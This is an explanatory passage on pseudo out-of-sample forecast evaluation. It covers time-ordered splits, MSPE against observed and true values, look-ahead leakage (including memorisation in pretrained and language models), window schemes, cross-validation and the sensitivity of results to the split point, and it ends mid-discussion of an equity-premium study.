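# Comparing forecasting methods on past data with time-ordered splits, relative errors and noise-corrected mean squared prediction error

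## What a pseudo out-of-sample evaluation measures

A pseudo out-of-sample evaluation uses existing data to estimate how accurately a method forecasts. The analyst picks a date in the past, fits the method to the data up to that date, forecasts a later value, and compares the forecast with what happened. The analyst then repeats this from many dates and averages the errors. Economists apply the procedure to inflation, output and exchange rates, but it suits any quantity recorded over time.

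Checking how closely a model fits the data used to build it is quicker, but tends to overstate the model's forecasting accuracy. Fitting means choosing coefficients that make the errors on those data small, so errors on new data will usually be larger, and the relation between the variables may shift after the fitting period. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined as many as 43 variables in each of seven developed economies over 1959–99. They found that a variable's statistical significance in the fitted data carried little or no information about whether it had been a reliable predictor.

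*Nonstationarity II*, a section of an open online econometrics textbook, gives a mild example. Its model predicts quarterly GDP growth from past growth and the gap between long and short interest rates. Fitted to 1981–2002, the model has a typical error of 2.39 percentage points. Forecasts for the forty quarters from 2003 to 2012, each from a model re-fitted to the data up to the quarter before, have errors with a standard deviation of 2.67. This slightly understates the forecast error, because a standard deviation ignores the average error, and these forecasts were on average about 0.65 points too high. Including the average error gives a root mean squared error of about 2.71. Some of the deterioration comes from the financial crisis, and more careful fitting would not have removed that part.

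The most direct test of a forecasting method is to publish forecasts and wait for the outcomes, but forty quarterly outcomes take ten years to arrive. A pseudo out-of-sample evaluation takes an afternoon because it uses outcomes that have already been recorded.

### Notation and steps

The analyst has observations $y_1, \dots, y_T$ of the quantity to be forecast and any other variables the methods use. The split point $R$ is the last period of the initial training data, and the remaining $P = T - R$ periods form the test period. Each forecast has an origin $t$, the last date whose data it may use, and a horizon $h$, the number of periods from the origin to the outcome. The forecast of $y_{t+h}$ made at origin $t$ is $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$, and the forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t}$.

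The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Choose the quantity, the horizon and the methods to compare.
2. Choose the split point $R$.
3. Set the origin at $t = R$ and fit each method using only data from period $t$ or earlier.
4. Forecast $y_{t+h}$ with each method.
5. Subtract each forecast from the observed outcome and square the result.
6. Move the origin forward one period and repeat steps 3 to 5, stopping at $t = T - h$, the last origin whose outcome is in the data.
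7. Average the squared errors for each method.

The average in step 7 is the raw mean squared prediction error, or raw MSPE:

$$\text{raw MSPE} = \frac{1}{P-h+1}\sum_{t=R}^{T-h}\left(y_{t+h}-\hat{y}_{t+h|t}\right)^2$$

The sum has $P$ terms at a horizon of one period but $P - 11$ at a horizon of twelve, because the first twelve-period forecast, made at the split point, is for the twelfth outcome in the test period.

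Step 3 makes the exercise worth doing. In Stock and Watson's example, a researcher forecasting the first quarter of 1990 estimates her model on data through the last quarter of 1989, as she would have done at the time. The restriction to earlier data covers the choice of model as well as its coefficients. If she picks the number of lags by some criterion, she must compute that criterion on the earlier data too. Whether to keep the oldest observations in the training window as the origin moves is a separate choice.

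### Four outcomes, two forecasts

In an invented example, a quarterly survey of about 300 firms estimates the percentage that plan to hire. Over eight quarters it gives 8, 11, 10, 15, 16, 12, 12 and 15. The split point is quarter 4 and the horizon is one quarter, which leaves four outcomes to forecast. The no-change method forecasts that the next figure will equal the latest one. The running-average method forecasts the average of all figures so far.

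At the first origin, quarter 4, the two forecasts for quarter 5 are the latest figure, 15, and the average of 8, 11, 10 and 15, which is 11. The outcome is 16, so the errors are 1 and 5. The origin then moves to quarter 5, the training data now include the 16, and the average rises to 12. The same steps repeat at each later origin.

| Quarter | Outcome | No-change forecast | Error | Squared error | Running-average forecast | Error | Squared error |
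|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | −4 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Raw MSPE | | | | 6.5 | | | 8.5 |

The running average was exactly right twice but still has the larger raw MSPE, because squaring turns its one miss of 5 into 25. MSPE is in squared percentage points, so many authors take the square root to return to percentage points, which here gives 2.92 for the running average and 2.55 for the other method. Four outcomes are too few to rule out luck.

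### The exchange-rate comparison of 1983

The famous early use of the procedure concerns exchange rates. By the end of the 1970s, economists had several models that explained the dollar's movements by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances, and fitted the data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of them, along with some purely statistical models, on the dollar's rate against the mark, the yen, the pound and a trade-weighted basket. Their monthly data ran from March 1973, the start of the floating-rate period, to June 1981. They made their first forecasts from data through November 1976, at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. Then they added the December data, re-estimated every model and forecast again, repeating this month by month through the sample. They compared the results with those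 of a random walk model, which amounts to the no-change method above and predicts that the rate at any future date will equal today's.

In their main comparison, none of the three economic models had a lower root mean squared error than the random walk at any horizon. In a variant that replaced money supplies with price levels, the random walk's error for the dollar/mark rate twelve months ahead was 12.98 percent, while the three models had errors of 15.25, 16.89 and 17.52 percent. The random walk also forecast poorly, with an error of 18.3 percent for the yen at the same horizon. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, wrote that it was surprising the finding had held up for 25 years. He also pointed out that he and Meese had never proved that the random walk was the better forecaster, only that it was no worse.

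Meese and Rogoff took the procedure from earlier work on macroeconomic models by Charles Nelson, Ray Fair and others, and called it "out-of-sample". In *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, Clark and McCracken (2010) credit the name "pseudo out-of-sample" to Stock and Watson.

The evaluation is called "pseudo" out-of-sample because the outcomes already exist and the analyst may well have seen them. Keeping them out of the fitting step is fairly easy, but keeping them from influencing which variables the analyst tries and which results she reports is much harder. Meese and Rogoff's results show how selective reporting could mislead. As a last check, they tried one of the economic models on three exchange rates that did not involve the dollar. The model clearly beat the random walk for the yen/mark rate at twelve months, with an error of 16.0 percent against 19.4, but not for the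 pound/yen and pound/mark rates. A researcher who ran all three and published only the yen/mark result would have appeared to have a striking success.

In their main comparison, Meese and Rogoff tried many specifications of the economic models and gave them the actual future values of money supplies, incomes and the other explanatory variables, which no forecaster in 1976 could have had. The models lost despite these advantages, which makes their failure more persuasive than a success would have been. However, because the models used actual future values, the comparison tested how well they fit new data rather than how well anyone could have forecast with them.

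### Error against the outcome and error against the true level

"Mean squared prediction error" has two meanings in the statistical literature. In forecasting it usually means the average squared gap between the forecast and the *observed* outcome, as computed above. In work on regression and curve fitting it often means the average squared gap between the prediction and the *true* value, which nobody observes.

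The hiring survey shows why these differ. The survey reaches 300 firms, and the forecaster presumably cares about all firms. Call the percentage among all firms the true level, $\mu_t$. The survey figure is then $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the test noise. For a sample of 300 and percentages around 14, test noise of about 2 points either way is ordinary. Because the numbers are invented, the true levels can be filled in:

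| Quarter | Observed outcome | True level | Test noise | No-change error against true level | Running-average error against true level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 14 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 14 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean square | | | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Measured against the true levels, the running average's two seemingly perfect forecasts were each 2 points off. Over the four quarters, the mean squared error falls from 6.5 to 2.5 for the no-change method and from 8.5 to 4.5 for the running average. Both drop by 4, which is the mean square of the test noise. The match is exact in this example, but with real data it holds only on average, and only if the noise is unrelated to the forecasts' errors against the true level. The methods still differ by 2, but the relative difference is larger, because the no-change method's error is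 now 56 percent of the running average's instead of 76 percent. When the true levels are unknown, correcting the measured errors in this way requires an estimate of the noise variance.

Test noise comes from measurement, so a quantity can be very hard to forecast and still have none. Stock and Watson note that asset prices are observed with negligible error. For example, the yen's recorded rate against the dollar on a given day is the actual rate, so the random walk's 18.3 percent error is error by either definition, and there is no noise to subtract.

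### The better model and the better forecast

An analyst can use the same table of errors to study two different questions. The first, about the population model, is which model would forecast better if she knew its true coefficients, as she would with unlimited data. The second, about the fitted method, is which method forecasts better when she has to estimate the coefficients from the available data.

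A model that is better in the population can forecast worse when its coefficients are estimated from a small sample. Suppose that $y_{t+1} = \beta x_t + u_{t+1}$, where $x_t$ and $u_{t+1}$ both have mean zero and variance 1, and the true $\beta$ is 0.1, so the model containing $x$ is better in the population. A forecaster who ignores $x$ and always forecasts zero has an expected squared error of $1 + \beta^2 = 1.01$. One who includes $x$ and estimates $\beta$ from $R$ past observations has an expected squared error of about $1 + 1/R$, where $1/R$ comes from the error in estimating $\beta$. This is 1.02 with 50 observations, which is worse than forecasting zero, and 1.0025 with 400, which is better. The two forecasts are equally accurate at about 100 observations.

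Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish accuracy at the true (population) coefficients from accuracy at the estimated ones. They note that a significance test for accuracy at the true coefficients can favour the larger of two models even when the smaller one had the lower MSPE in the data at hand. Such a result would mislead a reader who wants to know which forecast to use next quarter.

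Raw MSPE measures how well the fitted method forecasts. Staněk (2021), in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*, defines the target as the expected loss of the whole method, including estimation, when it has a training sample of a given length. The length matters because an evaluation that trains on 50 observations measures how the method does with 50, and a forecaster who now has 400 may find that the ranking of methods has reversed, as in the calculation above.

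Meese and Rogoff had less than a decade of monthly data, and they acknowledged that an estimated model might lose to the random walk through sampling error even if exchange rates did not quite follow a random walk. So in a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they estimated only the intercept and fixed the main coefficients at values drawn from economic theory and from earlier studies of money demand and prices, trying a wide grid of such values. At horizons under twelve months the models still failed to beat the random walk, which is evidence against sampling error in the coefficients as the main explanation. At horizons of two to three years, the random walk no longer consistently had the lowest error, according to Rogoff's later summary in *Monetary Models of Dollar/Yen/Euro Nominal Exchange Rates* (1999).

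## Setting up the data and the training window

A forecast made at origin $t$ may use only what the forecaster could have known at $t$. Statisticians call the use of later information leakage or look-ahead bias, and it usually makes a method look more accurate than it would have been. Leakage happens easily because the analyst has the whole series in one file and can run a single command over all of it.

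A training example can include data that were not yet available when the forecast was made, even if none of its dates fall after the forecast origin. Pollok (2022), in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, forecast how much the share prices of companies in the S&P 500 index would fluctuate the next day. The forecasts had to be ready by 3:55 pm so that a trader could act on them before the market closed at 4 pm. Because the day's fluctuation is not yet complete at 3:55 pm, Pollok left out the training example that paired yesterday's predictors with today's outcome.

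To forecast $h$ periods ahead, the analyst fits a method to pairs $(x_s, y_{s+h})$, where $x_s$ denotes the predictors in period $s$. At origin $t$ she may use only the pairs whose outcome a forecaster would already have had at the time. If figures come out $d$ periods late, this means $s + h \le t - d$. Suppose the hiring survey from the previous section came out a quarter late. At quarter 4 the latest published figure would be quarter 3's 10 instead of quarter 4's 15, and the no-change forecast for quarter 5 would miss by 6 points rather than 1.

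### How later information gets in

Statistical offices also revise their figures, sometimes years afterwards. Suppose late returns led the survey office to raise its quarter 4 figure from 15 to 16. An analyst who downloads the series today and runs the no-change method gets a forecast of 16 for quarter 5, which is exactly right. A forecaster at the time would have said 15. The remedy is to use data vintages, which are copies of a series as it stood on particular past dates, and to base each forecast on the vintage that was current at its origin. (Which vintage should supply the outcome is a separate matter, to do with noise in the outcome.)

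Many studies skip this step. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate from 130 economic and financial series, refitting their models every month on data up to that month. They acknowledge that they ignored revisions and the series' staggered release dates. Their errors therefore come from forecasts that used better data than anyone had at the time, and methods that rely on heavily revised series probably gain most from this.

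*Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (Monahan and da Silva, 2026) takes its European air-pollution data from a fixed snapshot, because the live source can change between two runs of the same code. The snapshot lets others repeat the study exactly, but it does not show what data a forecaster would have had at each forecast origin.

Preparing the data can also leak information from the test period. Many methods need predictors rescaled to a common mean and variance, and a mean taken over the full sample includes the test period. In the hiring survey, if the analyst computes the running-average forecast from all eight quarters, it equals 12.4 at every origin and its raw MSPE falls from 8.5 to 5.1. The running average then beats the no-change forecast, which has a raw MSPE of 6.5 and had previously done better.

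Choosing variables on the full sample does similar damage. With 100 observations and 100 candidate predictors unrelated to the outcome, the predictor that correlates best with the outcome over the full sample will typically show a correlation of about 0.27 by chance, enough to "explain" 7 percent of the variance. Part of that chance correlation comes from the test period, so the analyst can re-estimate the coefficient at every forecast origin and still report a gain that no forecaster could have achieved at the time.

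The remedy in both cases is to repeat every step at each origin, including steps that seem routine. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) compared methods for forecasting electricity demand. Some of the models received future weather data, which the researchers rescaled using statistics from the input window alone. For the models they trained themselves, that window was the preceding 168 hours.

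A method's settings, such as the number of lags or the strength of a penalty on large coefficients, need a separate validation period. Chi and colleagues tried neural networks of several depths and widths with 40 penalty strengths. They picked the settings that forecast best over the 1980s and 1990s, then kept those settings fixed and tested them on the years from 2000 onwards, re-estimating the coefficients each month. They warn that the validation errors have look-ahead bias because they chose the settings to do well in those years. They think the difference between validation and test errors is usually small if the analyst tries few settings and the economy does not change much. If an analyst adjusts the settings after seeing the test results, the test period becomes a second validation period and no longer protects against this bias.

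When the horizon is long, training outcomes can overlap with the test period. Suppose the outcome is average growth over the next twelve months and the analyst splits the data at month $R$. A training pair with predictors from month $R-3$ has an outcome that runs from month $R-2$ to month $R+9$, so nine of its twelve months lie in the test period. The condition $s+h \le t$ excludes this pair and leaves a gap of almost a year between the last usable predictors and the origin. Analysts in finance call this exclusion purging. It is easy to forget when the software splits the file by the date of the predictors.

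### Models that someone else has trained

All these remedies assume that the analyst fits the model herself. A pretrained model comes with coefficients that its developer has already estimated. Time series foundation models, for example, are neural networks trained on large collections of series from many fields, and most can forecast a new series without further fitting. The analyst can cut her own series off at the forecast origin, but the developer's training data may run well past it.

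Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 time series foundation models and counted 401 datasets. Only 6 percent of these had never been used to train any of the models. Some teams trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that others used to test their models on supposedly unseen data. These overlaps are hard to spot because the same data circulate under several names and at several frequencies. In documented cases, such overlaps improved test scores by more than 50 percent.

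Removing the test series from the training data does not fully solve the problem, because other series from the same dates carry some of the same information. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in 2024, in which Rodrigo and Ortiz trained a model on bus, road and train figures but no metro data. The mean absolute error of the model's metro ridership forecasts was 439 when the training figures stopped at the split point and 248, or 43 percent lower, when they continued through the test period.

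Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the test series, which is the most favourable case for this kind of leakage. Meyer and colleagues therefore tried a more diluted case, training a small neural network on 484 series, of which only seven were stock indices. The network had to forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. In one version the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran to December 2020. Up to the start of May, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190, against 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. After that their errors were nearly equal, at 108.3 and 108.7. A 12 percent advantage in one extraordinary episode shows that the leak exists, but is little evidence of its usual size. Meyer and colleagues write that its size in real foundation models is largely unknown.

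One way to keep test outcomes out of the training data is to test only on outcomes dated after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. This works, but it limits the length of the test period. If the latest training data ended six months ago, the test period is six months long.

Most studies do less than this. Kaljevic and colleagues compared four pretrained models with four that they trained themselves, using hourly demand from two grid operators and a utility. None of the three datasets appeared in the developers' published lists of training data. Chronos-2, a pretrained model, had the lowest errors on all three when the models had no information about future weather. However, checking the lists only covers direct overlap. The test years were roughly 1991, 2019 and 2025, and the developers may well have trained on other demand or weather series from some of those years,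 so part of Chronos-2's advantage could come from leakage like that in the Madrid case.

With language models, the leaked information can be the outcome itself. A model that predicts a company's share price from its 2019 headlines may have trained on articles that report what the price did. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes two conditions for this to bias the forecast: the model must have memorised the outcome for that company and date, and the memory must affect the forecast. The paper tests each condition with its own regression.

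*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares forecasts from two OpenAI models with different training cutoffs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, over the period after GPT-3.5's training data end. If the newer model forecasts better in that period, memory is a likely reason, although greater ability is another. The study also prompts the model to recall past currency returns, builds a benchmark portfolio from the answers, and counts only performance beyond that benchmark as forecasting.

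A cleaner solution is to train a separate language model for each year, on text from no later than that year. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains such models from scratch, using about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for each. These models are equivalent to data vintages and also allow the bias to be measured directly. The study scores each year's headlines with the previous year's model and with the latest one, then regresses returns on the earlier model's signal and the difference between the two signals. In another family of dated models, PIT-4B, the difference had a coefficient of 40.1 basis points (0.401 percentage points) and a $t$-statistic of about 11, so the later model's signal contained a good deal of information about returns that the earlier one's did not. The study argues that better training data are unlikely to explain this, because the leak-free versions in that family performed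 about equally well in every year after 2014.

### Fixed, expanding and rolling windows

After settling what information each forecast may use, the analyst has to decide how the training data change as the origin moves. For example, a series of ten periods with the split point at period 5 and a horizon of one period has five outcomes to forecast. There are three common schemes for choosing the training data for these forecasts.

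| Origin | Outcome forecast | Fixed | Expanding window | Rolling window of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 2–6 |
| 7 | 8 | 1–5 | 1–7 | 3–7 |
| 8 | 9 | 1–5 | 1–8 | 4–8 |
| 9 | 10 | 1–5 | 1–9 | 5–9 |

Under the fixed scheme, the analyst estimates the coefficients once, at period 5, and keeps them. The forecasts still change because she applies those coefficients to the latest values of the predictors. With an expanding window, she re-estimates the coefficients at every forecast origin using all the data so far, as Meese and Rogoff did with their exchange-rate models. With a rolling window, she also re-estimates at every origin, but drops the oldest period each time she adds a new one.

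At a horizon of three periods, only outcomes 8, 9 and 10 remain to be forecast, and the training data shrink even more. At origin 5, the analyst can pair the predictors from period 1 with the outcome from period 4, and those from period 2 with the outcome from period 5. The predictors from period 3 can't be used yet because their outcome arrives in period 6. An expanding window adds that pair at origin 6 and one more at origin 7, so even the last forecast uses only four training pairs.

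The fixed scheme fits the model once, while the others refit it at every origin, which can take a lot of computation for a large model. Chi and colleagues reduced the computation by starting each month's estimation from the previous month's coefficients, which let them cut the number of passes through the data from 500 to 100. Refitting less often, say once a year, also reduces computation. It is a good choice if the forecaster would refit that often in practice, since the evaluation is supposed to imitate what she would do.

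A rolling window gives the average error at one fixed training length, as in Staněk's definition of the target, while the expanding window in the table averages errors over training lengths from 5 to 9. If the method improves quickly with more data, the expanding window's average will overstate the error to expect from a model fitted to all ten periods.

### How much old data to keep

Old data make the estimated coefficients less erratic, but they mislead if the process has changed. A small calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose an outcome varies around its mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and at some point the mean shifted by $\delta$. The forecaster has $n$ observations from after the shift and $k$ from before it, and forecasts with an average. If she averages only the recent ones, her expected squared error is

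$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If she averages all of them, it is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+k} + \left(\frac{k\,\delta}{n+k}\right)^2.$$

The middle term is smaller than before because the average covers more observations. The last term is the squared bias that the old mean introduces. Keeping the old data lowers the expected squared error as long as $\delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{k}\right)$.

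With $\sigma^2 = 4$, 10 recent observations and 30 old ones, the recent average has an expected squared error of 4.40. The average of all 40 does better (4.24) if the mean shifted by half a point, but much worse (6.35) if it shifted by 2 points. The two errors are equal at a shift of about 0.73 points. So a forecaster may do well to keep data she knows is slightly out of date, particularly when she has little recent data.

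An analyst rarely knows when a shift happened or how large it was, so the choice of window is partly a guess about that. After a break, an expanding window keeps the old data permanently, though their weight declines, while a rolling window has dropped them all once its full length has passed. Pollok used a rolling window of 250 trading days because the behaviour of share prices changes, and mentions a compromise in which older observations gradually get less weight. Chi and colleagues, who had about twenty years of monthly data before their first forecast and 130 predictors to estimate coefficients for, used an expanding window. An analyst who tries several window lengths should compare them in the validation period, because picking the length with the lowest test error is tuning on the test period.

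### Cross-validation that ignores time order

All three schemes test a method only on outcomes later than its training data. Ordinary cross-validation drops this restriction. The analyst shuffles the observations, divides them into perhaps ten groups, and predicts each group with a model fitted to the other nine. Each observation is used as a test outcome once, which is useful when the series is short. But the model that predicts 1995 will have trained on 1996, and if the process was changing, the data on either side of 1995 show where the series was heading.

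Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, measured how much this matters. They took 62 real series, including water consumption, solar radiation, air quality and share prices, and set aside the last 30 percent of each. They estimated a forecasting model's error in eleven ways using only the first 70 percent. Then they refitted the model to the whole 70 percent, recorded its actual error on the held-out 30 percent, and ranked the eleven estimates by how close they were to that error. They did the same with 1,000 simulated series of 200 observations from each of three artificial processes.

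The best method depended on whether the series was stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations between neighbouring values stay the same over time. The artificial series were all stationary, and cross-validation generally gave more accurate estimates for them than a single split. Of the 62 real series, 31 passed a test of stationarity, and for these ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank of all eleven methods. For the other 31 it was among the worst, and the best methods were a single time-ordered split and a repeated version of it. The repeated version picks ten split points at random, trains on the stretch before each and tests on the stretch after. It also had the best average rank over all 62 series.

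On the real series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the time-ordered methods tended to overestimate it. For most purposes, overestimating the error somewhat is safer than underestimating it. Part of the overestimation probably comes from training on less data. The expanding scheme in the study began with a single block out of ten, so its early errors came from models fitted to a small fraction of the data the final model had.

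These results call for some caution because the ranks varied a lot from series to series, and the "actual" error for each real series comes from one final stretch, which may have been unusually easy or hard to forecast. The real series were half-hourly, hourly or daily, mostly with between 1,000 and 3,000 observations, so the comparison is less informative about quarterly economic data. Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of the artificial series from 100 to 3,000 observations, though, and saw no noticeable effect.

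There is also a theoretical argument for cross-validation. It holds that the method works for autoregressions, which forecast a series from its own past values, provided nobody could have predicted the errors from earlier ones. Bergmeir and co-authors gave an influential version of it in 2018. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that the condition is not enough. Write each outcome as $y_i = m_i + u_i$, a predictable part plus an unpredictable one with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\tilde m_{-i}$ be the prediction from a model fitted without observation $i$. The expected squared error in cross-validation is then

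$$E(y_i - \tilde m_{-i})^2 = \sigma^2 + E(m_i - \tilde m_{-i})^2 - 2E(\tilde m_{-i}u_i).$$

The analyst wants the middle term, which measures how far the model is from the truth. The first term is the same for every model, so it does not affect their ranking. The last term is zero when the observations are independent, but generally not in an autoregression. Leaving out observation $i$ does not remove $u_i$ from the training data, because $y_i$, which contains $u_i$, is the predictor for the next observation. The estimated coefficients therefore depend on the shock that leaving out observation $i$ was meant to exclude. The resulting bias can differ between models, so it can change which one ranks first.

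The bias disappears as the series gets longer, but Lusompa does not estimate its size in samples of realistic length. Cross-validation did well on Cerqueira and colleagues' artificial series with only 200 observations, which suggests that the bias is often small. An analyst with a short and plausibly stationary series can reasonably use cross-validation, preferably a form that keeps neighbouring observations together in blocks and drops those next to the test block. An analyst who suspects that the process has changed should use time-ordered splits.

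### One split or many origins: the PM10 studies

The choice of evaluation scheme can change the result even when every scheme respects time order. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) compares forecasts of the daily concentration of PM10, fine particles in the air, made one to seven days ahead for a monitoring station in Elche, Spain. It compares the no-change forecast with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and SARIMA, a classical model that here used recent values and a weekly pattern.

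First they fitted XGBoost once, on 2017–2022, and tested it on 2023. Its root mean squared error was 23 to 30 percent lower than that of the no-change forecast at every horizon. Then they moved the origin through 2020–2023, refitting XGBoost each month on an expanding window. (They call this "rolling-origin" because the origin moves, not because the window rolls.) In this test, XGBoost's error was 19 percent higher than the no-change forecast's at one day, about equal at two to four days, and 7 to 14 percent lower at five to seven. SARIMA, with coefficients from 2017–2019 that they never re-estimated, beat both XGBoost and the no-change forecast at every horizon. Its error was 3 percent lower than the no-change forecast's at one day and 20 percent lower at six.

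García Crespi and colleagues conclude that the static split overstated XGBoost's usefulness and that moving the origin reversed the ranking, but the evidence for a reversal is weaker than this suggests. They did not run SARIMA on the static split, so the only ranking that changed is XGBoost's against the no-change forecast. The two evaluations also covered different years. The moving-origin evaluation included 2020, when the pandemic disrupted traffic and the model had only three years of patchy data to learn from. A few bad months then could produce the same pattern. The pseudocode in their appendix also bases the no-change forecast on day $t$ but the models' forecasts on data up to day $t-1$. If the actual code did the same, the models used older data than the no-change forecast, which would hurt them most at one day ahead.

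Monahan and da Silva repeated the comparison with the same three methods at 425 European stations and 365 in the United States, and removed the main flaw by scoring both schemes on the same outcomes. The outcomes came from the last two years of each series, with one forecast origin at the start of each month. They counted a change of winner when the best method differed between the two schemes at four or more of the seven horizons. This happened at 35.3 percent of the European stations and 31.5 percent of the American ones. With nine methods instead of three, the figures rose to 60.2 and 67.4 percent.

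Some of this is to be expected when methods are similarly accurate. Two years of monthly origins give only about 24 outcomes per horizon, and at most stations the difference in accuracy between the methods was not statistically significant. Monahan and da Silva therefore also measured how often the most accurate method changes when the scheme stays the same but a detail is altered. Moving the monthly refitting date by fifteen days changed the most accurate method at 4.9 percent of European stations, and moving the end of the static training data by up to three months changed it at 0.8 percent. Switching between the schemes changed it far more often than either adjustment.

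The reason it matters so much is less clear. The static models were trained on older data, which in Europe ended a median of 637 days before the test period, but extending the data up to the test period made little difference. Monahan and da Silva's measure of how far the whole ranking moved, which runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (completely reversed), fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. The monthly refitting itself is therefore the most obvious remaining explanation.

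When they re-examined the Elche station, they found no change of winner. The original result reappeared only under a stricter rule for data completeness, so it depended partly on a decision about gaps in the record made before any forecasting began. The choice of test dates also had a large effect. In an early version of the fifteen-day check, the shift also changed which days they scored, and the rankings moved by 0.72, nearly as much as when they switched schemes. When they kept the scored days the same, the rankings moved by 0.23.

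## Choosing the split point and reporting several

Moving the split point changes which outcomes count, and in a short series one outcome can be enough to change the winner.

In the hiring survey, the no-change method beat the running average with the split point at quarter 4. The analyst could instead have chosen quarter 5 or quarter 6.

| Split point | Outcomes scored | No-change raw MSPE | Running-average raw MSPE |
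|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Quarter 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Quarter 6 | 7, 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The forecasts are the same in every row. The running average made its one large error in quarter 5, and a later split point moves that quarter into the training data, where the error no longer counts.

With any expanding window, or a rolling window of a set length, the forecast made at a given origin does not depend on when the test period began, so a later split point only drops the earliest errors from the average. Under the fixed scheme, a later split point also changes the coefficients and therefore every forecast.

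### Training length against test length

An early split point leaves little data to train on, so the first forecasts come from poorly estimated coefficients. If the split is late, there are few outcomes to score, and a run of lucky forecasts can decide which method scores best. The next table shows both effects for monthly US stock returns from January 1926 to December 2010, which Kolev and Karapandza (2017) tried to forecast in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*.

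| Test period starts | Training months | Test months | Extra error from estimating one coefficient | Chance error in raw MSPE | Events in the test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1935 | 108 | 912 | 0.9% | 5% | Second World War, 1973 oil shock, 1987 crash, dot-com collapse, 2008 crisis |
| January 1950 | 288 | 732 | 0.3% | 5% | 1973 oil shock, 1987 crash, dot-com collapse, 2008 crisis |
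| January 1976 | 600 | 420 | 0.2% | 7% | 1987 crash, dot-com collapse, 2008 crisis |
| January 2000 | 888 | 132 | 0.1% | 12% | Dot-com collapse, 2008 crisis |

The extra error for the first forecast of the test period is $1/R$, as in the earlier calculation with a single predictor. The chance error is the standard deviation of the raw MSPE divided by its expected value, which equals $\sqrt{2/P}$ when the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed. Stock returns have more extreme months than a normal distribution, so the actual chance error is larger. But the difference between two methods' MSPEs varies less than either MSPE, because a crash usually raises both.

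An early split point raises the expected squared error very little here for a model with one coefficient, but a great deal for a regression with 50 normally distributed predictors. Estimating the regression's coefficients would add nearly 90 percent to the expected squared error with 108 months of training data, and about 9 percent with 600.

Machine-learning methods often have many coefficients too. *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (2024) reports that conclusions about exchange-rate forecasts from such methods can be sensitive to the split. For accurate confidence intervals, it recommends a test period about a quarter as long as the training data. For its own test of whether exchange rates are predictable at all, it prefers two equal halves, because the longer test period makes real predictability easier to detect.

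A short series may have no good split point. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, cite Richard Ashley's finding that showing one method is significantly better than another typically takes more than 100 test outcomes. Forty years of quarterly data leave 53 test outcomes if two thirds of the data are used for training. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) avoids choosing a split point by using cross-validation, leaving out one year at a time.

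The events in the last column matter as much as the lengths. An evaluation that starts in 2000 mostly measures how the methods performed during two market collapses, which may not be what a forecaster wants to know. Relative errors can also change when outcomes become more or less noisy over time, even if the methods forecast the true level equally well throughout.

Habit plays a large part in where economists split the data. Some train on the first twenty years, while others reserve the last ten or twenty years for testing. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists published exchange-rate studies with training windows from 93 months (just under 8 years) to 104 quarters (26 years).

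### Twenty-one predictors at every split point

Kolev and Karapandza examined how much the split point matters when testing whether anything predicts the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on Treasury bills. They took 15 financial and economic variables from an influential study by Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal and added six measures of investor sentiment. For each variable, they fitted a one-predictor regression on an expanding window and compared its forecasts with the average premium up to that date.

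They repeated this for every split point that left at least 5 percent of the data on each side. At each one, they used 9,999 simulated histories to calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable if the variable had no predictive value.

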